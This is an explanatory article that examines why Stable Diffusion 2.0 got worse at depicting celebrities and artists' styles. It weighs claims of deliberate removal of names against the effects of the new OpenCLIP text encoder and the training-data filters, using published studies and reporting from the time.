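# Why Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost the ability to depict celebrities

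## How Stable Diffusion turns a name into a face

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. The company Stability AI and several research partners released version 1 in August 2022. Version 2.0 followed in November and version 2.1 on 7 December. All have open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and alter the model files. Version 1 could depict many famous people from their names alone. Version 2.0 was much worse at this, and users disagreed about why. Some thought Stability AI had removed the names on purpose. Others blamed a new text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers, or a filter against adult content that had cut too many people from the training images.

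These explanations place the fault at different points in the model or its training, so judging them requires some knowledge of how the model turns a name into a face. A "likeness" here means an image that a viewer can recognise as a particular real person.

### From prompt to picture

Given the prompt "a photo of Keanu Reeves", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Version 1 uses the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model for matching images to captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) gives the size of CLIP's list as 49,152 tokens, all in lower case. A common name may have its own token, while a rare one is split into several. At this stage, the name is represented only by positions in the list, which contain no information about the actor.

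The text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that similar things lie close together. In each layer of CLIP's encoder, a token's numbers can pick up information from the tokens before it. The numbers for "Reeves" can therefore reflect the "Keanu" before it, which is how the two words come to stand for one particular man. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind version 1, the model passes on this output without pooling it into a single summary of the prompt, so the next stage receives an embedding for every token.

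Stable Diffusion draws the picture in a compressed space. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. A separate network learns beforehand to compress pictures and to restore them. In Stable Diffusion, it reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels need. The program starts by filling such a grid with random noise. A network called a U-Net estimates the noise in the grid, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the result goes through the U-Net again. A typical run takes 50 passes, according to *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025). A decoder then converts the final grid to pixels in a single pass.

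The prompt acts on every one of those passes through layers called cross-attention, which *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), a paper on steering Stable Diffusion, locates at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q holds a row of numbers for each location in the picture. K and V each hold a row for every token in the prompt, computed from the text encoder's output, and d is the number of entries in each row of Q or K. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for each pair of location and token. The softmax turns the scores at each location into weights that add up to 1, and the location receives a mixture of the rows of V in those proportions. Where a face is forming, "Reeves" might get a large weight and "photo" a small one. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) maps these weights for Imagen,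 another image generator with layers of this kind, and shows which part of a picture each word affects.

For some of the later version 1 models, CompVis left out the caption in 10% of training examples so that the U-Net also learned to work without one. During generation, the program can then strengthen the prompt's effect by comparing the U-Net's estimates with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. This has little effect on a name that hardly changes the estimate.

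### How the encoder learns names

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together. Each training step uses 32,768 pictures with their captions, and the encoders turn every picture and every caption into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The step then adjusts both encoders to make the embeddings of the 32,768 matching pairs more similar and those of the roughly 1.07 billion mismatched pairs less similar. CLIP uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

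CLIP learns names as a by-product of matching pictures to captions, without being given a list of famous people. Suppose a batch contains a picture captioned "Keanu Reeves at a premiere" among many other pictures of men in dark suits. The encoders make fewer errors if the embedding of his name is close to the embedding of his face.

Radford and colleagues measured how well CLIP matched names to faces by giving it photographs of celebrities and a list of names to choose from. The model whose text encoder was later used in Stable Diffusion 1 picked the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% of the time from 1,000, where guessing would give 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI never published the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, but said it had collected them with 500,000 search terms, including the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, so the names of film stars were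 very probably on the list.

CLIP may not need a person to be very famous to learn their face. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) trained a CLIP model on 2.8 million image-text pairs in which each person of interest appeared only 75 times, and it could still match names to faces. Both tests also use the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion leaves out when it generates a picture from text. They are still good evidence that the differences between CLIP's text embeddings for people's names correspond to differences in their faces.

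Stable Diffusion's makers did not train the text encoder any further, which is the most important point for the dispute. Rombach and colleagues had trained a text encoder and the U-Net jointly. For Stable Diffusion, CompVis instead used a "fixed, pretrained text encoder", an idea it credits to the Imagen paper. Version 2 works the same way with a different encoder, OpenCLIP, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*.

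A training step for the U-Net starts from a captioned picture. The program compresses the picture, adds some noise ε to it, and hands the U-Net the noisy grid z, the position t in the noising schedule and the caption's embeddings c. In the basic version of the training, the error is

‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the U-Net's estimate of the noise. The training changes the U-Net to make this error smaller and leaves the encoder as it was. If the encoder gives two names exactly the same embeddings, no quantity of further pictures will let the U-Net tell them apart. If the embeddings differ a little, the U-Net can in principle learn to magnify the difference, though it presumably needs more examples to do so.

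### Two conditions for a likeness

Stable Diffusion can therefore produce a likeness from a name only if the text encoder gives the name a distinctive embedding and the U-Net has trained on enough pictures with that name in the caption to link the embedding to a face.

CLIP learned its text embeddings against photographs, so the embedding of "Keanu Reeves" may well carry dark hair and a beard. The U-Net still has to learn from pictures of him how to turn that embedding into his face rather than another dark-haired man's. Braunstein and colleagues took human ratings of 1,000 everyday objects on 229 attributes, such as whether the object is dangerous or light, and tried to predict the ratings from the numbers inside Stable Diffusion. The predictions were most accurate from the last layers of the text encoder, and they concluded that the rest of the model acts as a "visual decoder". That conclusion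 may not extend to faces, because they didn't test people and a rating for danger is much less detailed than the shape of a jaw.

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on both conditions. The researchers counted the training images of several hundred celebrities and used a face-recognition model to score how closely the generated faces matched the real ones. In version 1.1, the score was near 0 for people with very few images and rose to about 0.5 for those with the most, as we would expect if the U-Net needs captioned examples.

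The actress Thandiwe Newton is one exception. She had only 172 images under that name but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images carried the spelling "Thandie Newton". The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so a face learned under one spelling appears under the other. This does no harm here because both names belong to the same woman, but it would produce the wrong face if they belonged to different people.

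Cacee Cobb is the opposite kind of exception. She had 706 images, more than many celebrities whom the model depicts well, but its likeness of her was poor. She was alone in only 6 of the images, and Verma and colleagues suspect that other people in the frame keep the model from linking the name to one face. Their hypothesis rests on a handful of cases, but it fits the mechanism, since a caption does not show which person in the image it names.

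If the encoder places a name's embedding close to another celebrity's, the picture shows that celebrity or a blend of the two. If it places the embedding among those of unfamiliar names, the picture shows a generic face. The face is also generic if the encoder works but the U-Net was trained on too few pictures of the person, because the U-Net can then use only the rest of the prompt and whatever the name suggests about sex or origin.

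*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) illustrates what "generic" means in practice. Ghosh and Caliskan asked version 2.1 for front-facing photos of "a person" and compared them with pictures from more specific prompts. The photos most resembled those of men, and they resembled pictures of people from Europe (an average similarity of 0.71) much more than those of people from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41).

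A generic face could therefore result from either failure. The face of a different celebrity is more likely to come from a failure in the encoder, but a U-Net trained without pictures of one person may also draw the person with the nearest name in its training data. Separating the causes would require changing one part of the model while keeping the other fixed. A badly drawn face is also weak evidence by itself, because the model cards for versions 1 and 2 both warn that faces and people "may not be generated properly".

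### Where the names come from, and where a limit can go

The U-Net's captioned pictures come from LAION-5B, a public index of 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION, a non-profit organisation, compiled it with sponsorship from Stability AI and the AI company Hugging Face. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the short description a web page provides in case an image fails to load. LAION then ran OpenAI's CLIP on some 50 billion candidates and discarded about 90% of them because the image and text did not match well enough. This filter probably favoured people whom CLIP could already recognise, because an image whose alt-text was only a name was less likely to pass if CLIP had not learned that name.

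Names occur only in the alt-text. Each entry has a link, the text, the picture's dimensions, its CLIP similarity, and scores for watermarks and sexual content, but no field for who is in the picture. According to the datasheet in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, people "may be identified through the associated text". To remove celebrities, a developer would have to search the captions for names or run face recognition on the images. A photograph of Reeves captioned "man on a motorcycle" helps the U-Net learn to draw men and motorcycles, but not to connect Reeves's name with his face. Captions can also name people who aren't in the picture. Verma and colleagues found that the person or art style named in a caption was present in only about 60% of the images, and some pictures captioned with the name of Tom Cruise's mother do not show her.

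A developer can limit a model's ability to depict real people at several stages. The earliest is pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast number of captioned images. Leaving out images of a person, or deleting the name from their captions, weakens the U-Net's link between the name and the face. A filter aimed at something else, such as sexual content, can accidentally have the same effect if it discards ordinary pictures of people. The text encoder is pretrained separately on other data, so a developer who uses a finished encoder also inherits its ability or inability to tell particular names apart.

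Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of images. Stability AI made version 2.1 by fine-tuning 2.0, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). If a model's weights are open, users can fine-tune it too, either to add a person or to suppress one.

Filters on prompts or outputs do not change the model itself. A website can refuse a prompt that contains a celebrity's name, or check the finished picture before showing it. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* reports that people at the time could pay to use Stable Diffusion online with content filters, or download it for free and run it without them. Only a limit built into the weights applies to people who download the model.

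Stability AI trained version 2.0's U-Net from scratch, so none of the faces version 1 had learned carried over. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder and a newly filtered set of training images, so both conditions for a likeness changed at once.

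## What users lost in version 2.0, and the claim that names were removed on purpose

Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November 2022. It could generate pictures at 768 by 768 pixels as well as 512 by 512, and it came with companion models for enlarging pictures, repainting parts of them, and making new pictures that keep the depth of an old one. Users soon noticed that the new version did some things worse. *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (Vincent, 2022), published in The Verge, reported that nudes and pornography, photorealistic pictures of celebrities, and imitations of particular artists had become harder to produce.

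In its release post, Stability AI described a filter against adult images but did not mention celebrities or artists. Users discovered those losses when prompts that had worked in version 1 stopped working. The best-known case was the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. People had routinely added his name to all sorts of prompts because it made the pictures look more accomplished, but in 2.0 it no longer produced anything much like his work. Much of the dispute over removal was about him. Users wanted his style rather than his likeness, but his case is relevant to celebrities because an artist's name passes through the same text encoder and U-Net as an actor's.

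### O'Connor's side-by-side tests

*Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2* (O'Connor, 2022), by an educator at the software company AssemblyAI, is one of the more systematic comparisons. O'Connor gave versions 1.5 and 2.0 the same prompts with the same random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the starting noise, so one prompt gives a different picture with each seed.

O'Connor's first celebrity prompt was just "keanu reeves". He ran it in both versions with three seeds, each with and without a negative prompt (a list of things the picture should not contain, such as "blurry" or "extra limbs"). That made 12 pictures, and he judged the two versions comparable.

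O'Connor then put celebrities into scenes, using two prompts and a negative prompt every time. Version 1.5 tended to do better, and one of 2.0's attempts at Robert Downey Jr. seemed to show Steve Carell. O'Connor had expected a gap, but not such a large one after the result for Reeves. One possible reason is that a face in a scene fills only a few cells of the grid on which the U-Net works, and the rest of the prompt weakens the name's effect. A weak link between name and face might then be enough for a portrait but not for a scene. Or 2.0 may have learned Downey's face less well than Reeves's.

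O'Connor tested Rutkowski's style with four seeds. Version 1.5 imitated it and 2.0 did not, a result he called "drastic". Describing the look without naming an artist restored some of the stylisation in 2.0, but the pictures were still worse than those from 1.5.

He also tested the prompt "infinity pool", which has nothing to do with people, and 2.0 again did worse than 1.5. One of its three pictures was almost incoherent and another contained a patch that did not fit. A long negative prompt improved 2.0 a good deal and 1.5 less. Some of the disappointment with celebrities may therefore have come from a general weakness of 2.0 with short prompts that people had worked out on version 1. That weakness would explain an ugly portrait of Downey better than a portrait of Carell.

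O'Connor wrote that his experiments were "not rigorous or exhaustive". He compared a few images from a few random seeds by eye. This is probably enough evidence for Rutkowski, since the difference was large and many users reported the same thing. The evidence on celebrities is thinner, since the versions were about equal on one prompt and 2.0 was worse on two. It does suggest that 2.0 had not completely lost the ability to depict celebrities, which matters for the claim that Stability AI had removed them.

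### How users reacted

Vincent quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "They have nerfed the model." In video games, developers "nerf" a character or weapon by making it weaker, so the complaint implied that somebody had weakened the model on purpose. Another Reddit user called the removal of sexual images "censorship" and thought it contrary to the spirit of open source. Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* quotes a comment from Discord, the chat service where Stability AI talked to its users. The commenter also used the word "censorship", for parts of the dataset going missing, and asked, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?"

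Users making these complaints often confused a removal that Stability AI had announced with others that it had not. One user in a round-up by the design magazine Creative Bloq argued that 2.0 could not match earlier models because the company had removed most of the high-quality images from the dataset. Stability AI had removed a large number of images to get rid of sexual content, so users could easily have assumed that it had removed the artists and film stars too.

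Some users were more positive about 2.0. One on Discord told others that it followed prompts better and made more coherent photographs. A Reddit user in the Artnet article expected "the best of both worlds", with fewer legal problems for the company and a good model for everybody else once people had added back what they wanted. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, similarly described the model as a pizza base for users to put their own toppings on. In an interview for Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), he said that he was getting criticism "from all sides", but that people online were 1% of his audience and he was building for the other 99%.

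Some of the anger also faded as people learned to write prompts for the new model. Four days after the release, Romero (2022) wrote in his newsletter, *What You May Have Missed #10*, that good prompts fixed some of the apparent problems, perhaps most. But he had written in an earlier article that no amount of skilful prompting would bring back the missing names, because Stability AI had removed them.

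### The case for deliberate removal

That earlier article, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, gives the fullest version of the claim. According to Romero, Stability AI trained both the text encoder and the image models on a subset of LAION's data, after removing most sexual content and pictures of celebrities. The company kept the works of famous modern artists, he writes, but deleted their names from the captions. The model would then still have learned from Rutkowski's pictures of dragons, but without connecting them to his name.

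Romero thinks Stability AI did this to avoid lawsuits. Programmers were already suing Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on code from the web, and he saw no difference between what those companies had done to programmers and what Stability AI had done to artists. He argues that if the company had cared about protecting artists for their own sake, it would have done so from the start.

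Some circumstantial evidence supported this. Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that Rutkowski had joined other artists that autumn in asking Stability AI to take their work out of its models. When Vincent asked Mostaque whether the changes were an attempt to head off legal challenges, Mostaque did not answer. Meyer (2022) called the legal motive "a reasonable assumption" in the Fortune article *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*. Creative Bloq went further, reporting that Stability AI itself said it had reduced the model's understanding of celebrity likenesses. Such an admission would nearly settle the matter, but the magazine does not quote it, and the release post contains nothing like it.

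The best support came two years later from researchers outside the dispute. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce an embedding of a picture's style that depends as little as possible on its subject. They chose 96 artists, most from the WikiArt database of fine art and a few popular with Stable Diffusion users, and averaged the embeddings of each artist's real paintings into a prototype. They then had version 2.1 make several pictures from the prompt "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name. They scored each picture by the dot product of its embedding with the prototype, where a higher score means a closer match. After looking through the results, they took a score below 0.5 to mean that the style was absent and one above 0.8 as a strong sign that it was present.

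This is a better measure than users' screenshots. Thirty people without training did worse than the network when asked to pick out two works by the same artist. The network still makes many mistakes. In a test on paintings by 1,119 artists, its closest match was by the right artist about 65% of the time. Averaging over many paintings and several generated pictures should remove some of that error.

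Version 2.1 imitated Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov well, but Rutkowski and the digital artist Ruan Jia badly. Somepalli and colleagues also compared how versions 1.4 and 2.1 imitated six artists, and found that 2.1 had lost the styles of Rutkowski, Ruan Jia and Amano. The researchers relied on a news report for Rutkowski's removal. They inferred that Stability AI had either left Ruan Jia, Amano and three others (Wadim Kashin, Anton Fadeev and Justin Gerard) out of the training data or made the finished model unlearn them. The pattern does look suspicious, because several of these artists are working illustrators who are popular with Stable Diffusion's users and might sue, while 2.1 could still imitate Seurat, who died in 1891.

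### What Stability AI said it did

Mostaque would not discuss the motive with Vincent, but he said "There has been no specific filtering of artists here" and confirmed that artists' images were still in the training data. He attributed the change to the new text encoder. His account contradicts what most users believed, but it may not contradict Romero, who agrees that the images stayed and claims that only the names were removed. Deleting an artist's name from every caption would ordinarily count as filtering, but Mostaque did not mention captions.

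Mostaque did not mention celebrities either. The closest thing to a denial that covers them is his Discord remark, quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not." He said anyone who wanted them would have to add them by fine-tuning. This suggests that celebrities were scarce in LAION's data to begin with and that Stability AI had no need to delete them. But the remark is about what LAION collected, not what Stability AI did with the collection afterwards. Mercury reports a broader assurance that the company had done nothing to favour certain results. Meyer applies Mostaque's explanation to celebrities as well as artists, but he is summarising Vincent, and the words Vincent quotes are about artists only. None of these is an explicit statement that Stability AI left the pictures of celebrities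 alone.

The technical documents support Mostaque's account. Stability AI's model card lists a filter for explicit images, based on LAION's estimate of how likely each image is to be sexual, and a filter on aesthetic score, a predicted rating of how attractive an image is. It lists no filter on names. Two weeks later, Stability AI blamed the adult-content filter for 2.0's trouble depicting people. This is not proof, because a company could leave an embarrassing step out of its documents.

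Mostaque's word can't settle the question either, since he had angry users and possible lawsuits to think about. But it isn't obvious why he would lie about this in particular. He openly defended removing sexual images, which had made people at least as angry, arguing that an open model should not be able to depict both children and pornography. He also told Vincent that future versions would use datasets from which artists could withdraw. If Stability AI had already removed the artists who complained, he could have told them so and taken credit for it.

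A legal motive is plausible, but it fits other explanations equally well. O'Connor did not believe that anyone had deliberately filtered out the artists, yet he thought that dropping OpenAI's encoder might protect the project from some liability. Romero's argument is about copyright, which covers a painting but not a face, so it doesn't explain why the company would delete celebrities. Deleting artists' names while keeping their paintings would also have been an odd remedy, because the company would still have been training on their work without permission, which was what they objected to most. A founder who expects to end up in court has good reason not to discuss his motives with a reporter, whether or not he had the names removed.

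### Why a missing style does not prove missing images

Somepalli and colleagues drew a conclusion about the model's training data from measurements of its output. That inference is weak, because a failure in the text encoder can have the same result as missing pictures. Version 2.0's training set could have contained a thousand of Rutkowski's paintings, all captioned with his name, and the style score would still have been low if the new encoder gave "Greg Rutkowski" nearly the same embedding as many other unfamiliar names.

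Comparing 1.4 with 2.1 doesn't show whether names were removed on purpose, since the encoder and the selection of training images both changed between them. The comparison with Midjourney shows only that another company's model could handle such names. The affected artists' popularity with users is also weak evidence. Stability AI might have singled them out for that reason, but they might equally be artists whose names OpenAI's encoder happened to recognize and the new one did not.

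Somepalli and colleagues were fairly careful about this, writing that they "postulate" the removals. Their outside evidence was a single article from the news site Decrypt, with a headline about Rutkowski being "removed from Stable Diffusion". They found the article after finishing the study and did not describe what it was based on. They also did not mention Mostaque's denial, which was more than a year old by then.

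Some of their other results don't fit well with Romero's claim that 2.0 had lost every artist, living or dead, whose name people had been using. Version 2.1 imitated Seurat and Afremov, and also scored well on Carne Griffiths, a contemporary artist. A deletion list could have missed Griffiths, and the fine-tuning that produced 2.1 might have restored some of what was lost. Still, the loss was patchier than Romero's description suggests.

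Version 2.0's images of Keanu Reeves are stronger evidence against the claim that celebrities were removed on purpose. O'Connor found that 2.0 depicted him about as well as 1.5 did, and since 2.0's U-Net inherited nothing from version 1, it must have trained on captioned pictures of him. A company trying to delete celebrities would surely have removed one of the best-known actors in the world. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a general removal of celebrity images, though it rests on three seeds and one man's judgement, and it doesn't rule out a short list that left Reeves out.

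### Checking the claim against LAION's captions

Outsiders can check part of Romero's claim, unlike most claims in this dispute. If someone had removed artists and celebrities from LAION's own data, a text search of its public captions would show it.

People had built tools for such a search before 2.0 came out. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, describes one he made with Andy Baio that covered about 12 million of the images used for version 1, all with high aesthetic scores. It found 9,576 captions naming the actress Charlize Theron, 9,268 naming the painter Thomas Kinkade, and only 15 naming Greg Rutkowski. The sample was about 0.5% of the images on which version 1 first trained, so the full dataset may well contain many more by Rutkowski. Still, his name seems to have been rare in the captions long before anyone accused Stability AI of removing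 him. Version 1 imitated him well anyway, so rarity cannot fully explain what happened in 2.0.

Somepalli and colleagues ran a similar search for their own purposes, on a set of the same size with the same minimum score. They searched for about 5,600 names of artists, art movements and materials. After they discarded the most common terms and the dead links, they had 3,840 terms and about a million images. So LAION's public captions contained many artists' names. If anyone deleted them for 2.0, it must have been Stability AI, in its own copy.

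A fuller check would apply the model card's two filters to the whole public index and count the captions naming each celebrity before and after. It would then compare the share that survived with the share for ordinary captions such as "man in a suit". If thousands of captioned pictures of Robert Downey Jr. survived, the published filters would not have left 2.0 short of examples, and something else would have to explain its trouble depicting him. If hardly any survived, the filters could have caused the problem even if nobody meant to remove celebrities.

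Such counts have their own errors, since a search for "Prince", for example, finds many pictures unrelated to the singer. Willison's tool has also been offline since December 2023. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* describes another site, which let people search more than five billion LAION images. Those searches might turn up paintings by Rutkowski that lack his name, but they would do little to support Romero's case, because web pages often show a picture without crediting the artist.

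The search also can't reveal a deletion that Stability AI made privately after applying the published filters. Detecting one would require the final list of training images and captions. Without that list, nobody can fully rule out deliberate removal, but the only evidence for it is a plausible motive and a loss of styles that a change of text encoder could also have caused.

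## The claim that the new text encoder caused the loss

Mostaque blamed the loss of celebrities and artists on the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, an encoder that LAION had trained on its own public data. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not."

The remark leaves out several steps. OpenAI's private data contained many captioned pictures of famous people, so CLIP learned distinctive embeddings for their names. LAION's data contained fewer such pictures, so OpenCLIP learned distinctive embeddings for fewer names. Stability AI kept the encoder fixed while it trained the U-Net, so the U-Net received a weak signal for many names and learned the corresponding faces badly or not at all.

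Cross-attention makes a weak signal harmful. The U-Net computes each token's row of V by multiplying the token's embedding by a learned matrix W, so if two names have embeddings a and b, their rows differ by (a − b)W. If a new encoder makes a − b ten times smaller, the U-Net needs a W ten times larger in that direction to draw the two faces as different as before. The larger W also magnifies any irrelevant difference between captions that lies in the same direction.

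Mostaque could not count the celebrities in OpenAI's data. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying that CLIP "was great, but nobody knew what was in it". He presumably inferred what the data contained from what CLIP could do, which is reasonable but is not a measurement. O'Connor states the same claim as fact without a source. Verma and colleagues, who found that 2.1 needs more training images of a person than version 1 does, also suspect the encoder and cite O'Connor. These sources may all rely on Mostaque, so their agreement adds little evidence.

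Mercury reports that the company says it only moved from CLIP to LAION. That can't have been the only change, because 2.0 also came with a new filter against adult images.

### The two encoders compared

Version 1 uses the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, and version 2 uses the text half of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. "L/14" and "H/14" describe the image half, a "large" or "huge" network that processes a picture in squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Most of the figures below come from *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022), LAION's announcement of the new encoder. The number of values per token comes from *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), a Stability AI paper on a later model.

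| | CLIP ViT-L/14 (version 1) | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the text encoder | 124 million | 354 million |
| Values per token sent to the U-Net | 768 | 1,024 |
| Training data | 400 million pairs, private | 2.3 billion pairs, public |
| Passes through the data | 32 | 16 |
| Pairs processed in total | about 12 billion | 32 billion |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.4% | 78.0% |
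| Right picture in the top five for a COCO caption | 61% | 73.4% |

The new encoder is better by these measures. Beaumont hoped its larger text half would improve the encoder's understanding of text, and suggested that models like Stable Diffusion would benefit from a better CLIP. But ImageNet tests recognition of categories such as dog breeds and household objects, and COCO's captions describe everyday scenes without naming anyone, so an encoder could improve on both and still get worse at celebrities.

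The versions may also differ in which layer of the encoder they use. Version 1 uses the last layer, while version 2 appears to use the second-to-last, as Podell and colleagues did with both encoders in their later model. Training shapes the last layer most directly for matching whole captions to pictures, so an earlier layer may keep more detail about individual words. Using the earlier layer might help with names, but this is a guess.

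The evidence on padding is better. The encoder's input always has 77 places for tokens, and a short prompt leaves most of them empty. Kim and No (2026) explain in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that version 1.4 fills them by repeating the end-of-text token. CLIP's training compares pictures only with the embedding at that end token, so that embedding comes to summarise the whole prompt. If the prompt is just "keanu reeves", version 1's U-Net receives about 70 near-copies of a summary of his name. Version 2.1 fills the empty places with a neutral token instead.

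Kim and No studied prompts that make version 1.4 reproduce a picture from its training data. For 458 of these prompts, they blanked out different parts of the embeddings and used a copy-detection score to compare the results with the original output. The score averaged 0.42 when they blanked out the words of the prompt, close to the 0.5 at which they consider two pictures nearly the same. It fell to 0.07 when they blanked out the padding instead.

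So the change of encoder could have weakened names even if OpenCLIP distinguishes them well, because version 2 lost the repetition. This evidence alone does not show that the effect was large, since copying a picture is different from drawing a likeness, and a U-Net trained from scratch with neutral padding can learn to rely on the words. Kim and No also put neutral padding into version 1.4 without retraining it. The copying score fell to 0.14, but pictures from 1,500 ordinary prompts matched their captions as well as before. Prompting that modified model with celebrity names would show how much version 1's likenesses depended on the repetition.

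### What LAION trained OpenCLIP on

O'Connor writes that OpenCLIP was trained on an "aesthetic" subset of LAION-5B without sexual images, and The Decoder gives a similar account. The Algorithmic Bridge adds that Stability AI had removed pictures of celebrities from that subset. If these accounts were right, the filter could have damaged the encoder as well as the U-Net.

LAION's documents contradict this. *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14* lists the English subset of LAION-5B as the training data, and Beaumont's announcement mentions no aesthetic selection. Training processed 32 billion pairs in 16 passes, or about 2 billion per pass. The whole English subset has 2.32 billion pairs, so a filter could have removed only a small share. The mistake probably arose because Stability AI used a filtered aesthetic subset to train 2.0's U-Net.

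Beaumont announced the encoder on 15 September 2022, ten weeks before 2.0 came out, and LAION released it for anyone to use. Anyone who wanted to remove celebrities from it would have had to do so before then, in a general-purpose model that LAION was promoting as the best open one of its kind. The adult-content filter therefore affected the pictures the U-Net learned from, but not the encoder.

### Whether LAION lacked celebrities

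Version 1's U-Net also learned from LAION's pictures and drew celebrities well, so LAION must have had enough captioned pictures of them. Willison's small sample of it contained thousands of captions naming Charlize Theron.

Hintersdorf and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection, for 507 actors and found every one. They then looked for people who would be missing by choosing 18 European actors unlikely to appear in English-language films or television. Ten were in the captions too.

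So Mostaque's "LAION does not" is wrong if taken literally, but it could still be right about proportions. *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (Bhat and Jain, 2023) notes that OpenAI collected up to 20,000 pairs for each of its search terms. An actor of modest fame who had a search term could have appeared in thousands of the 400 million pairs. LAION took what it found on the web, where a few stars account for a large share of the pictures. OpenAI's data may therefore have been richer in moderately famous people, even if LAION had more pictures of Theron. But LAION filtered its data with CLIP, which should have narrowed any such gap.

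### How well the encoders match names to faces

In a more direct test, *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) showed models photographs of 500 celebrities and had them choose each name from a list. A small version of OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 88.7% of the time. MetaCLIP, a model of the same size and design trained on 400 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, scored 70.1%. SigLIP, which differs in its training method as well as its data, scored 47.0%.

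The gap between CLIP and MetaCLIP is the best support for Mostaque's view of OpenAI's data. The two models have the same design and were trained on collections of the same size, so most of the difference probably comes from what the collections contained. But LAION selected OpenCLIP's training pairs differently from MetaCLIP's, used more than five times as many, and trained a much larger text encoder on them.

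Rubab and colleagues also found that CLIP's accuracy depends on fame. In a second set of photographs, it named 16.0% of the people who had one picture in the set and 87.1% of those who had more than 50. If OpenCLIP's training data covered celebrities less well, we would expect recognition of the less famous ones to decline first.

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, using 144 people who each appeared in fewer than 300 of its captions. For each person, a model received up to 30 photographs and chose among 1,000 names, with the caption phrased in 21 ways. A person counted as recognised if the right name was the most frequent choice for at least one phrasing. On average, each model recognised more than 69% of the people, and none recognised any of the eight people who were absent from the captions. The largest model recognised about three in five of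 the people with only 25 to 50 pictures in the training data.

One success in 21 is a generous standard, but guessing would almost never meet it. An encoder can clearly learn the names of quite obscure actors from LAION's data. The encoder in version 2 is larger than any of these three and was trained on more data, so it should do at least as well.

That still doesn't show whether OpenCLIP does as well as OpenAI's CLIP. Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend so much on the people and photographs used. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022), a paper on a model that learns from video, reports that the small CLIP named celebrities from a list of 120 with 86% accuracy. But the larger CLIP whose text half is in version 1 scored only 59.2% with a list of 100 in the test by Radford and colleagues. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), which reports the same test, gives 52.8% and 56.4% for two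 other OpenAI models, the second much larger than the first. Size seems to help a little, which would favour OpenCLIP.

Bhat and Jain did compare models of both sizes on the same photographs, but they tested only the image encoders. For each of 202,599 celebrity pictures, they checked whether the most similar other picture showed the same person. ViT-L/14 was the best of the CLIP models, with 80.95%, while ViT-H/14 was the best at finding the person among the five most similar pictures, with 89.88%. The larger ViT-H/14 evidently distinguishes faces well, but the test involved no names.

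The text encoder also doesn't have to store a face in detail. Rubab and colleagues gave a generator called Stable unCLIP the ViT-H/14 embeddings of real photographs. The generated faces usually had roughly the right hair, age and expression, but two face-recognition models gave them average similarities to the originals of only 0.10 and 0.17. Two real photographs of the same person scored about 0.5. If the embedding of a photograph produces such a poor likeness, the embedding of a name probably does little more than label the person. An encoder could then be somewhat worse at matching names to faces and still be good enough for Stable Diffusion, as long as it gives different names distinct embeddings.

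None of these studies compared how well the version 1 and version 2 encoders distinguish the same names. Both encoders are public, so the comparison would be easy. A researcher could embed several thousand celebrities' names with each encoder and compare each name's distance from its nearest neighbour with the usual distance between names.

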